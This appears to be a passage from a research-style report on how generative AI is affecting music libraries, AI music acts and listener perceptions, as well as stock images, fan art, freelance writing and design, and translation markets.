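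Film and television producers have further problems because they usually have to guarantee to a distributor that they have all the necessary rights, and insure themselves against claims. Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026) argues that insurance coverage may matter more to music supervisors than piracy. AI music can also lack copyright protection, because no human wrote it. A YouTuber might not care, but a brand that used such a track as its signature tune might be unable to stop a competitor from using it too.

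AI music would also save television producers very little. Petrie points out that programmes often use good library music without paying an upfront fee. The library and composer earn performance royalties later, which broadcasters commonly cover with a flat payment to a collecting society. A producer gains nothing by replacing one free track with another, and a track that a society won't register earns no royalties for anyone. Even quiet background music on television may therefore be safer from AI than the songs played in supermarkets.

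### Libraries that sell training data

Some libraries are helping AI companies solve their quality and legal problems by licensing music to them for training. Production music is unusually good training data because a library often controls all the rights and has already described every track in words. Text-to-music models have to learn from music paired with such descriptions. Alex Bestall, head of the library Rightsify, realised around the time of ChatGPT's release that the descriptions were valuable as well as the songs, and called licensing the catalogue "a pretty quick and easy choice". *Production Libraries Are Licensing to AI Companies* reports fears that such deals could degrade the whole sector, which it values at $1 billion.

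The deals have since spread to marketplaces. The distributor Symphonic lets its artists opt in to one run by SourceAudio, where AI companies can license music as data (Creative Industries News). The British music library MediaTracks sees training licences as a "clear opportunity" alongside ordinary licences for video. Epidemic also paid for outside datasets in 2025 to develop its own models.

The Production Music Association, a trade body for libraries, is much more cautious. In *AI Training Licenses*, it asks whether short-term income justifies training a system that could permanently reduce demand for a library's music. It advises libraries to demand a ban on outputs that compete with production music, limits on the styles a model can generate, and a continuing share of the AI company's revenue. AI companies have a strong reason to refuse the ban, because a music generator that couldn't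 compete with production music would be of little use to many of their customers.

A single library also gains little by refusing to license its music for AI training. Training a competitive generator takes hundreds of thousands of songs, and possibly millions. In a collection of one million tracks, a catalogue the size of Epidemic's would make up about 5.5%. A library that sells keeps its whole licence fee, but its tracks contribute only a small part of the AI's improvement, and most of the harm falls on other libraries. If it refuses, the AI company can buy from a competitor. Each library can therefore sensibly decide to sell, even if all of them would be better off refusing.

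A library that bought a composer's tracks outright may be able to license them for AI training without asking the composer, depending on the contract. Epidemic has set aside a $1 million bonus pool for musicians whose tracks customers alter with its AI tool Adapt. That is about half a percent of its yearly revenue, or $18 for each track in the catalogue.

Training deals also reduce the legal risk that still keeps some buyers with human libraries. A brand that won't use Suno's music because of the lawsuits might use a generator trained only on licensed tracks, particularly if the seller offered a solid indemnity. The seller would have to charge enough to cover its licence fees, but it could spread them over millions of tracks.

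## AI songs that people choose to hear

Since the middle of 2025, several acts that rely wholly or largely on AI have reached audiences in the millions. One of their songs has entered the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, which combines streams, radio play and sales. This success is unexpected if AI replaces background music first. AI should then do worst with songs that people look up by name, because these listeners care what they play and can easily play something else.

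### A rapper's synth-pop hit

In early June 2026, Fenix Flexin, a member of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, released "Rubberz", a synth-pop song with a British-sounding vocal. Some people who heard previews suspected that it was made with AI. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that he denied this. The song reached No. 58 on the Hot 100, making it the biggest AI hit on that chart so far.

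There is strong evidence that software produced most of Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz". Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated* (2026) describes how the producer Medasin reproduced the song's vocal style with a song generator called Treblo. Medasin also noticed that the filename of one "Rubberz" snippet contained "Sonauto", Treblo's former name. Fenix responded by posting the song's separate vocal and instrument tracks, but Medasin showed that software can split any finished recording into tracks like these. Treblo then released a detector for its own output, with a stated false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. Stereogum ran the detector on "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo".

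*So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer* (Catlin, 2026) reports that Fenix admitted in August to using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording. Medasin believes Fenix layered his own voice over Treblo's output, so the finished record may not be entirely synthetic.

People who played "Rubberz" in July therefore had good reason to suspect AI, though they could still believe Fenix, and the song stayed popular. Streaming figures from before and after the admission would show whether knowing for certain made a difference, but none seem to be public.

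The song is also an imperfect example of attentive consumption. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* calls it one of the biggest records of the year, but says it sounds most like TikTok. Many people probably first heard a few seconds of it behind someone else's video.

Fenix's listeners didn't have to switch to an unfamiliar artist to hear "Rubberz", because they already knew him as a rapper. This partly answers Powell's objection that AI music gives listeners no reason to switch. A synth-pop record would normally need a singer who can do that voice, and perhaps some instrumentalists, but Fenix seems to have got most of this from an app. He kept the money this saved and can still collect an artist's usual royalties. In cases like this, AI displaces people who would otherwise have worked on the record, but not the credited artist.

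Other rappers have adopted the method or the sound. Tyga told fans that AI had helped make the album *$tarface*, though he says he wrote it and performed all the vocals. According to Defector, Future's "Hollywood" imitates "Rubberz", though "Hollywood" seems to have been made by people.

### Acts with invented singers

Most other successful AI acts have no famous person attached. The table lists the best known, along with "Rubberz" and one disputed case. The Velvet Sundown's figures and Xania Monet's streams come from Jack Righteous' *AI Music in 2025*, a blog for people who make AI music, so they are less reliable than the chart positions. Breaking Rust's listener count comes from Tom's Guide's *This artist has 200,000 subs and just scored a Billboard No. 1*.

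| Act | Audience | What listeners knew |
|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown (rock) | 1.4 million monthly Spotify listeners; top song over 2 million streams | Many heard it before its AI origin became news |
| Breaking Rust (country) | Two weeks at No. 1 on a download chart; over 2 million monthly listeners | Openly AI |
| Xania Monet (R&B) | No. 30 on a radio chart; 17 million U.S. streams | Openly AI |
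| Sienna Rose (R&B) | Over 3 million monthly listeners; top song over 5 million streams | Posed as a real singer |
| Fenix Flexin, "Rubberz" | No. 58 on the Hot 100 | Fenix denied it for about two months |
| Josh Fawaz, "Like a Prayer" (disputed) | No. 63 in Britain; No. 67 in Australia | Fawaz credited AI vocals and drums after it was a hit |

Xania Monet is the avatar of Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi who uses Suno to turn her poems into R&B songs. Jones reportedly received a $3 million advance from a record company, which suggests the company expected the audience to last. The lyrics come from a person with something to express, which may help explain why listeners who know the songs are made with AI still like them.

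AI also lets the people behind an act test several identities within months, which a human singer could hardly do. Between September and December 2025, whoever runs Sienna Rose uploaded at least 45 songs and ten albums, presenting her first as a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, then as a brunette, and finally as a Black R&B singer. When the R&B songs took off, the other two versions disappeared from most services. Three of the songs reached Spotify's American viral chart in January 2026. Selena Gomez used one in a post about the Golden Globes but removed it after people began to ask whether Rose existed. Deezer's detector flagged many of the songs as AI.

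Josh Fawaz's 2026 cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" is a harder case. Critics have called it entirely AI. Fawaz, an Australian producer and DJ who has released music since 2015, now credits AI for the vocals and drums, and posted a video showing how he used Suno to generate the vocals. How much of the rest is his own work is still disputed. Much of the cover's appeal also comes from the original song, which people wrote in the 1980s, and the songwriters still earn royalties from the cover.

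Fawaz's success also owes a lot to radio programmers choosing songs for listeners. The track was the most played song on Australian radio for a week in July but never got above No. 67 on the national singles chart, so programmers liked it much more than people who pick their own songs did. The same problem applies to Xania Monet's radio hit, which a station chose for its listeners.

### What a chart position measures

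Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" led Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts only paid downloads, in early November 2025. It sold 2,500 copies that week, according to the *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data. The chart's leader sold 5,200 in the matching week of 2024 and 11,100 in 2020. Most people have stopped buying downloads, so a song now needs very few sales to reach the top.

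We can convert those sales into streams with Luminate's formula for albums. It counts either 10 song sales or 1,250 streams by paying subscribers as one album, so one sale is worth 125 streams. Breaking Rust's 2,500 sales in its chart-topping week were therefore worth 312,500 streams. Alex Warren's "Ordinary", the most-streamed song in the United States that year, averaged about 16 million American streams a week after its release, so Breaking Rust's sales were worth about 2% of that.

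A purchase is still good evidence of attention, because a playlist left running can generate streams but not purchases. Some people clearly wanted that AI song enough to pay for it. But 2,500 sales don't show whether there are a few thousand such people or millions, and because downloads cost around a dollar each, a modest promotional budget could buy the same chart position.

Monthly listener counts can mislead in the opposite direction, because Spotify includes anyone who has played an artist at least once in the past 28 days, even if the song came from a recommendation feed. The Velvet Sundown's top song had about 1.4 streams for each of the band's monthly listeners, and Sienna Rose's had about 1.7. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that most people tried the songs once or twice and few became fans.

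Streams over a longer period are better evidence. The video-editing company Kapwing, which itself sells AI tools, estimated in July 2026 that the ten biggest AI acts on Spotify had a total of about 595 million streams, worth $2.38 million. Wollen (2026), in *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*, reported that the leader was Enlly Blue, a 1950s-style blues act with more than 95 million streams. Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* explains that the company took the best-known acts from a database of AI artists, looked up their total streams and multiplied by a flat $0.004, so the stream counts are more reliable than the earnings. MusicRadar's *Meet the AI 'artist' that's earning four times the average wage* reports 45 million Spotify streams in 2025 for an act called Blow Records.

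These acts have done well compared with most musicians, but they are small by industry standards. "Ordinary" had 2.4 billion streams worldwide in 2025, about four times the all-time Spotify total of all ten AI acts combined. Johan Röhr is an even better comparison, because his mood music had passed 15 billion Spotify streams by 2024. An AI supplier would not need any fans to take over 4% of those plays, which would match the combined total of the ten biggest AI acts.

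Kapwing's list leaves out acts that have successfully hidden their use of AI, and it might also leave out a known human performer like Fenix. Charts are also becoming a worse guide to how popular AI songs are. In August 2026, the Australian industry body ARIA announced a ban on songs created largely or wholly by AI, so these songs will be missing from the Australian charts however many people play them.

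### Songs that people make for themselves

Some people use Suno to make songs for one person or a few friends. Someone might type in a joke about a colleague's retirement, or a poem for a daughter's birthday, and get back a finished song. They will probably listen to it closely, at least the first time, because it's about someone they know.

Attention makes people more likely to choose AI for these songs, which is the opposite of what the prediction assumes. In the switching rule, attention protects human work when a fully attentive listener values the human version more. But a professional love song doesn't name the listener's partner or mention the hotel where the couple met, so the listener may value the AI song more than any human song they could afford. The value gap is then negative, and listening more closely gives them a stronger reason to choose AI.

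Personal songs may do little harm to musicians' income, though, because most people who make a birthday song with Suno would never have paid for one. The song is more likely to replace time they would have spent listening to other music. AI could still take work from musicians who write songs to order for weddings and anniversaries.

Less listening doesn't always reduce royalties. If a Spotify subscriber spends an hour a day playing with Suno instead of streaming albums but keeps their subscription, their money still goes into the royalty pool, and Spotify divides it among slightly fewer streams. This shifts a little money from the artists they would have played to other artists. Musicians as a group lose money only if the subscriber cancels, or if the listener was on a free tier where fewer hours mean fewer adverts.

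The data also capture almost none of this use. Deezer can count only the tracks that people send to streaming services, so its figures exclude songs that stay on Suno. Jones's poems are the exception, because a private way of making songs led to a public musical act.

### Can people hear the difference?

The most widely quoted listening test comes from Deezer. In 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and included a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. Wendel reports that 97% "couldn't tell the difference". That figure depends heavily on how Ipsos scored the test, which Deezer's summary doesn't explain, so it doesn't necessarily mean that only 3% of people can recognise AI music.

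A 97% failure rate is worse than random guessing under either of two scoring rules. If people had to label each of three songs as AI or human and passed only by getting all three right, guessers would pass one time in eight, so 87.5% would fail. If people knew that exactly one song was human and had to pick it, two-thirds of guessers would fail.

People might do worse than a coin toss because they assume that music is human unless something sounds wrong. Imagine listeners who can't hear any difference and call each song AI only 20% of the time. Their chance of labelling all three correctly is:

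> 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

About 97% of them would fail, as in Deezer's test. A "don't know" option could have a similar effect. Requiring listeners to get all three songs right also hides partial ability, since someone who is right about each song 80% of the time would still fail about half the time. Deezer's result is strong evidence that ordinary listeners can't reliably spot AI songs, but the 97% figure doesn't measure how similar the songs sound.

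*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) is easier to interpret because each trial paired one AI song with one human song, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Listeners did no better than that when the pairs were random. Random pairing makes the task hard because listeners have to separate signs of AI from differences in style, such as those between a folk song and a dance track. The human songs also came from independent artists on the music-sharing site Jamendo, so AI can evidently pass for an unknown independent musician, which is a lower standard than matching a star.

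A third experiment suggests that people sometimes hear a difference between AI and human music but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), one group heard calm and upbeat music without labels. For the upbeat music, 56.9% correctly identified which piece was AI and which was human. For the calm music, only 13.7% did, while 80.4% thought the human piece was AI and 76.5% thought the AI piece was human. People who couldn't tell the pieces apart wouldn't agree so strongly, so something about the calm AI piece sounded more human to these listeners.

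The calm result fits the prediction quite well, since calm music resembles the music on sleep and study playlists. But the experiment is small, with percentages consistent with about 51 people, and the result of one calm comparison may reflect a dull human piece as much as a good AI one.

### What happens when listeners find out

In the same experiment, 94.1% of people who preferred the calm AI piece believed that a human had composed it, as did 63.2% of those who preferred the upbeat AI piece. The researchers conclude that people who seemed to prefer AI were really preferring music they believed was human. That belief may have shaped their taste, or they may have liked a piece first and then assumed that anything so good must be human. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control what listeners are told about who composed the music.

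Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement tested how listeners respond to AI songs in experiments they summarised in the online publication ProMarket in May 2026. The most useful one, from 2024, independently varied whether a song was made by AI or by humans and whether listeners learned its origin. The songs were pop and electronic dance music, and the researchers measured how likely people said they were to listen again and how much they would pay to hear the song.

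When people weren't told which songs were AI, they said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. When they learned that a song was AI, they were less eager to hear it again and less willing to pay. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. An earlier experiment by the same team, also in 2024, used only electronic dance music and found that an AI label didn't lower ratings of songs or playlists, with or without vocals.

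AI songs started ahead, so a drop after disclosure could leave them behind human songs, level with them or still slightly ahead. These outcomes would affect musicians very differently, but the ProMarket article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes to show which occurred. The study also asked people whether they would play a song again, and their answers may not match what they would actually do.

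The contrast between genres makes sense if pop fans care more about the artist than dance fans do. Many people follow a pop star's life and hear the songs as part of it, while dance tracks often have producers few listeners could name. Disclosure would then matter most where the artist is part of the appeal, regardless of how closely people listen.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, participants rated music that carried an AI label, a film soundtrack label or no label. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with no label and 3.15 with the soundtrack label. So the AI label did no measurable harm compared with no label, but people liked the music more when they thought it came from a film. That gap is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant with roughly 178 participants. Ratings of emotional intensity didn't differ between the groups.

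If this result holds up, musicians may gain more from proving their work is human than from getting platforms to label AI music. But a soundtrack label also suggests professional quality and a story, so human authorship may not explain the whole bonus.

All of these experiments asked people to listen and give an opinion, so participants had to pay attention. Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to test the prediction, in which people would hear AI or human music while they work or cook, and researchers would record what they skip, how well they do the task and whether they notice a change.

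### When attention protects human work

We can use these results to refine the switching rule by splitting the value gap into two parts:

> c_H − c_A > a(q + kh) + r

Here *q* is the difference in quality that people can hear, *h* is the extra value they place on a human maker, and *k* is the chance that they know AI made the work. As before, *a* is attention, *r* is risk, and the left-hand side is the buyer's saving.

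In the earlier example, the saving is $49, the risk is $5 and the value gap under full attention is $100. If people hear no difference, *q* is zero and the whole $100 comes from caring who made the music. If everyone in a fully attentive audience knows the track is AI (*k* = 1), the buyer would lose $105 by switching, which is more than the $49 saving, and so stays with the human track. If the audience listens just as closely but only one listener in ten knows, the loss is $15 and the buyer switches.

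When listeners can't hear the difference between AI and human music, their attention therefore protects human work only if they know who made it and care. Fenix's denials kept *k* low, but he risked being proved wrong. Electronic dance music seems to have a low *h*, so disclosure does little for its producers. A singer with longtime fans has a high *h*, and those fans would usually find out if AI had replaced the singer's voice.

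Attention still matters indirectly, because someone who looks up an artist is more likely to see an AI label or read about a scandal than someone who plays music to fall asleep. Low-attention music may therefore remain more exposed to replacement even if AI music sounds just as good. But this depends on whether listeners can find out that AI was used. Deezer labelled one of Sienna Rose's albums as AI-generated, but in January 2026 Rose's Spotify profile still described an anonymous neo-soul singer, so even a devoted fan could read it carefully without learning that AI was involved.

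### Stated dislike and actual listening

In surveys, many listeners object to AI music. In Luminate's survey of American music listeners, 44% said they would be less interested in music if they knew generative AI had produced it. Luminate also asked about five uses of AI, from writing lyrics to singing a new song. Depending on the use, 38% to 46% were uncomfortable, 25% to 31% were comfortable and the rest, around 30%, were indifferent.

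Opinion of AI music has also been getting worse. According to Michigan Public, Luminate's measure of net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, and dropped notably among young people. In Deezer's November 2026 survey, again by Ipsos, 37% of Americans saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians, down 17 points in a year. Wendel reports that across the eight countries, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement. People were more relaxed about AI in production, mixing and mastering, which 45% found acceptable.

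These survey results are compatible with millions of people playing AI songs, because a hit needs only a small minority of listeners. Breaking Rust's 2 million monthly listeners are less than 0.3% of Spotify's users. If a quarter of people are comfortable with AI singers, the potential audience is very large even if everyone else refuses to listen. Surveys like these can give a rough idea of how large the market for openly AI music might become, but they can't rule out individual hits.

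Curiosity also makes the early streaming numbers hard to interpret. In the 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once to see what it was like. News stories about an AI band therefore bring it listeners who may never return, and a few million streams can come from people who dislike the idea of AI music.

Listening to AI songs doesn't show that people's stated dislike of them is insincere, because most of these listeners heard the songs without a label and had no chance to act on their opinion. Openly AI acts are a fairer test, and so far they have attracted real but small audiences. This is what we would expect if most people avoid AI music when they recognise it and a minority don't mind.

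In Deezer's surveys, 45% of streaming users in 2025 and 41% in 2026 said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes such music from search results, which would let it compare how many people want a filter with how many use one. Low use could simply mean that people rarely change their settings. A more informative measure would be how often listeners abandon a song after seeing Deezer's AI label, compared with similar songs on services that don't show one.

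## Stock images, freelance commissions and translation

One stock image marketplace already labels every AI image and lets buyers filter by that label, similar to the filter Deezer is planning. Many buyers have chosen AI images anyway. Stock images serve much the same purpose as stock music. For example, a journalist writing about petrol prices picks a photo of someone filling up a car from the search results and puts it above the article, where readers will barely glance at it.

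### What AI images did to human sales

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied this marketplace, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. For copyright reasons, it still banned AI from "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news.

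The ban gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search keywords, including 395 brand names such as Starbucks, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the new policy's effect. If, for example, human uploads fell by 25 a month under ordinary keywords and by 5 under brand keywords, they would attribute the difference of 20 to the policy. A weak economy or a change to the website should affect both groups and cancel out.

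The table shows their results along with newer estimates from the same project, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Change relative to brand keywords | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| All active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| Active non-AI sellers | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
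| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

(The 2025 column is converted from the paper's logarithmic coefficients. Its introduction gives 78% for images and 39% for sales, which are the raw coefficients read as percentages.)

Both versions estimate a loss of around 30% in human sales, even though the market as a whole grew. Combining the rows doesn't give AI's market share. The 2025 estimates would leave human work with about 37% of new images, but Goldberg and Lam report 64%. The difference is probably because their method weights small and large keywords equally, and AI grew fastest in small ones.

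The comparison group isn't ideal. Before the policy, 82% of new images under brand keywords sold, compared with 24% under ordinary ones. But the two groups had followed similar trends, which matters more for this method. Photographers might also have moved from ordinary subjects to brands, which would exaggerate the effect. Goldberg and Lam tried another comparison group designed to reduce this problem and got largely consistent results.

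Some of the decline in human uploads came before any competition from AI, with a fall of about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the policy taking effect. Some photographers therefore seem to have left in anticipation. Those who left probably weren't the best, since the quality of new human images rose slightly. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave".

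Price doesn't explain why buyers chose AI images, because the marketplace charges the same for every picture. Under the switching rule, buyers should therefore choose an AI image only if they like it at least as much. Many probably did, because AI gave them more pictures to choose from and some fitted the article better. Others may have had no preference and picked one of the many AI images in the results. On a plan that costs $30 for ten images, the seller gets $1 per image, however it was made. The saving went to the people selling AI images, who didn't have to travel or hire a model.

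Pictures of people support this explanation. Photographing people is expensive, which gives sellers more reason to use AI. Total production rose by about 145% under keywords whose images mostly show people and by 87% under the rest. The prediction implies that AI would reach pictures of people late, since they are probably among the most noticed stock images. Human output fell slightly less for pictures of people, however (17%, compared with 23%), perhaps because photographers could supply the signed releases that the marketplace requires for recognisable people.

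Human photographers on the image marketplace had far larger losses than any we can see in the accounts of the music library Epidemic Sound. One likely reason is that Epidemic's catalogue is human-made, so subscribers have to go elsewhere for AI tracks. The image marketplace shows AI and human pictures in the same search results, and buyers can judge each one in a second.

### Fan art and personal commissions

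With stock images, we can't separate the effect of low attention from the effect of someone else choosing the image for the viewer. Fan art is a better test because people choose it themselves and look at it for its own sake. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime- and manga-style art with more than 100 million registered users, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* In October 2022, the American company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics. A comic needs its characters to have the same hair and clothes in every panel, and the generator couldn't do this reliably.

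Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, looking only at people who hadn't switched to AI. The illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to the comic artists', and by 14.3% among those who linked to a commercial page, such as one selling subscriptions. Their posts also received fewer bookmarks. Both declines were larger for artists who drew series that had attracted many AI images, which suggests that competition, and not just low morale, was at least partly responsible.

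A plausible explanation for this result is that many fans care more about the character than about the artist, so someone who wants another picture of Pikachu can get one from an AI user. This seems more likely than low attention or price, because these viewers were paying attention and Pixiv is free to browse. The 10% fall was in uploads rather than income, and it was much smaller than the loss of sales on the stock image marketplace.

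*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found the opposite effect in commissioned art, where orders and revenue rose after generative AI arrived. Most of the increase came from personal rather than commercial orders, and established artists benefited most. On Pixiv, AI users competed with artists for the same viewers, whereas a customer who commissions a picture still hires an artist, and an artist who works faster with AI can take more orders.

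### Which freelance jobs fell first

Clients on freelance platforms such as Upwork hire people for individual tasks, like designing a logo or writing ten product descriptions. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that changes show up sooner there than in ordinary employment, where contracts are rigid and each job combines many tasks.

The early studies found losses in both text and image work. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both work and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found that image generators reduced posts for image-creation jobs by 17%. Posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive jobs within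 eight months of ChatGPT's release.

"Writing and coding" is too broad a category to test the prediction. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million job posts into 116 narrow groups. They classed 12 groups as substitutable, meaning that a non-expert could do the work about as well with a language model, and 45 as unaffected. Posts in the substitutable groups fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones by September 2023. About half of that gap came from growth in the unaffected groups. In absolute terms, substitutable posts fell by about 11%. (Teutloff and colleagues give 7%, but they subtracted one percentage from the other instead of multiplying.)

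| Type of job | Change relative to unaffected jobs |
|---|---|
| Writing "About us" pages | −59% |
| Writing about real estate | −52% |
| Translating Western European languages | −23% |
| Writing for blogs | −20% |
| Fiction, editing and scripts for explainer videos | No significant fall |

Several checks point to ChatGPT as the cause. The groups had followed similar trends before its launch, and the effect disappeared when the researchers tested a false launch date six months earlier. Applicants per post rose by about 22%, almost entirely because there were fewer posts rather than more freelancers. The figures for individual groups are less certain. Teutloff and colleagues advise focusing on the extremes, so the difference between blogs and translation may not be meaningful.

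The extremes fit the prediction fairly well, since most people who read fiction read it closely and few people read an "About us" page that way. But home buyers read listings carefully, and real estate writing fell almost as much as writing for "About us" pages. Both kinds of text are short and formulaic, and the client already knows the facts. An estate agent can give ChatGPT the details of a flat and see at once whether it has invented any features.

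Fiction probably held up for a different reason, which is that the ChatGPT of 2023 couldn't write a good book from start to finish. That would have protected ghostwriters however closely people read. The researchers' example of a job post asks for ghostwriting, creative writing and an ebook, and readers can't be attached to a ghostwriter when they don't know who wrote the book.

### Newer evidence on writing, design and video

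*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in each category's share of Upwork job posts, with data up to June 2026. The table converts these into relative changes.

| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
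| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writing was still declining more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork posts for content writing had already fallen at more than twice the rate of posts overall. People now use ChatGPT to do a lot of this work themselves. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled.

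These figures are descriptive and lack the comparison groups of the earlier studies. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the message that AI changes freelance work instead of ending it. Only 43 of the 63 categories fit a simple replacement story, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT loses share and other work gains it.

Video and animation gained share, which is the clearest problem for an explanation based on price, because video is expensive to make and clients could save a lot by using AI. Clients often want a finished product, and generating a clip is only part of producing one. Some are also hiring people to work with the new tools. Among posts that mention AI, tasks such as producing videos became more common between 2023 and 2025. We can't tell from a count of posts whether each job now pays less or takes fewer hours.

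The small decline in graphic design may hide larger losses in parts of the field. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used AI, and seven said it was replacing human work. One of the designers, Mostafizur Rahman, said a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one "in at most 15 minutes". A logo is hardly background work, since clients may look at it every day for years and want customers to remember it. But customers rarely know who designed it, and clients can see immediately whether they like it.

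Clients in exposed fields also seem to care less about which freelancer they hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used 2.26 million Upwork contracts up to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how much work each freelancer would get, then measured how much the prediction depended on price and how much on credentials, reputation and self-description. After ChatGPT's release, those personal details became about 7.8% less important in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, and price became 1.1% more important. These changes were small, but largest at the end of the period. Siddiq and Zhang had most profile details and prices only from March 2026, so they had to assume that these hadn't changed much.

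*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses spending data from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills. Among firms that had used freelance platforms before ChatGPT, the platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Stevens estimates that the firms most reliant on freelancers spent only 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance platforms.

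That number probably overstates AI's effect. Stevens chose firms that were paying freelancers in early 2022, and some would have finished their projects and stopped anyway. The firms that relied most on freelancers were also already cutting back before ChatGPT, as Stevens acknowledges. The data cover all freelance work, including programming, so we can't tell from them how much creative work was lost.

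### Translation as a hard case

Translators were losing work to software years before ChatGPT, and according to one forecast they will suffer the largest losses in the audiovisual industry. If attention protects human work, subtitles and instruction manuals should instead be among the last things that AI replaces, because people watching a Korean film in English read nearly every line, and someone wiring a boiler reads the manual very carefully.

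Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse in places that used Google Translate more. Those places might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable and found the same pattern. An instrumental variable here is something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other effect on translators' jobs.

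The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of American translators and interpreters almost stopped growing around 2010, and that their pay relative to the average peaked at about the same time. The industry's revenue still grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to the researchers' summary for Convoco, but that increase of about 10% was less than inflation.

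The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) is a useful warning against blaming ChatGPT for every decline that followed its release. For translators, though, an earlier kind of AI caused at least part of the decline before ChatGPT.

Software now does much of the translation work in China. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in a talk that technology alone delivers nearly 30% of translation tasks and that people correct a machine's draft in about another 40% (樊, 2026, *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*). The industry's output shrank in 2025, but the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to them.

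Translation prices have fallen too. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026) reports that written translation used to cost 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters and now commonly costs 150 to 200 or less. The older price was for high-end work, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. The four translators in the article also blame the pandemic and foreign companies leaving China. AI subtitles have replaced interpreters on smaller jobs, and total interpreting orders have fallen by at least 20%.

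### Why close reading didn't protect translators

Translation was expensive because almost every job is new. A composer can sell the same track to thousands of video makers, which made stock music cheap before AI, but a translated boiler manual is useful only for that boiler. At 400 yuan per thousand characters, translating a 20,000-character manual costs 8,000 yuan, so the boiler's manufacturer saves far more by using AI than a YouTuber does by replacing a library track.

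The reader's attention also has little influence on the buyer of the translation. The boiler company chooses the translation, and the person reading it has already bought the boiler. Careful reading can therefore give human translators less protection when someone other than the reader makes the choice. In the switching rule, attention counts only to the extent that the buyer of the translation expects to lose money through complaints, returns or lost sales. That expected cost may be very low even when someone reads every word.

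Ease of checking doesn't explain the replacement of translators well, because the buyer often can't read the result. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports experts' warnings that errors become harder to find as machine translations sound more natural. This may not make buyers more cautious, since a company that can't read Portuguese can't judge a human translator's work either and may choose on price. Difficulty in checking protects translators and interpreters mainly where a mistake could have very serious consequences. One of Huxiu's interviewees, who runs an agency specialising in medicine, charges up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end interpreting and has a stable income.

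*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a similar split, in which the cheaper parts of the market are under threat but excellent translators at the top are still in demand. In *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), translators describe their work as a craft, but market forces and decisions made by those above them largely determine their working conditions. Their skill protects them only if the person paying can recognise it and has a reason to care about it.

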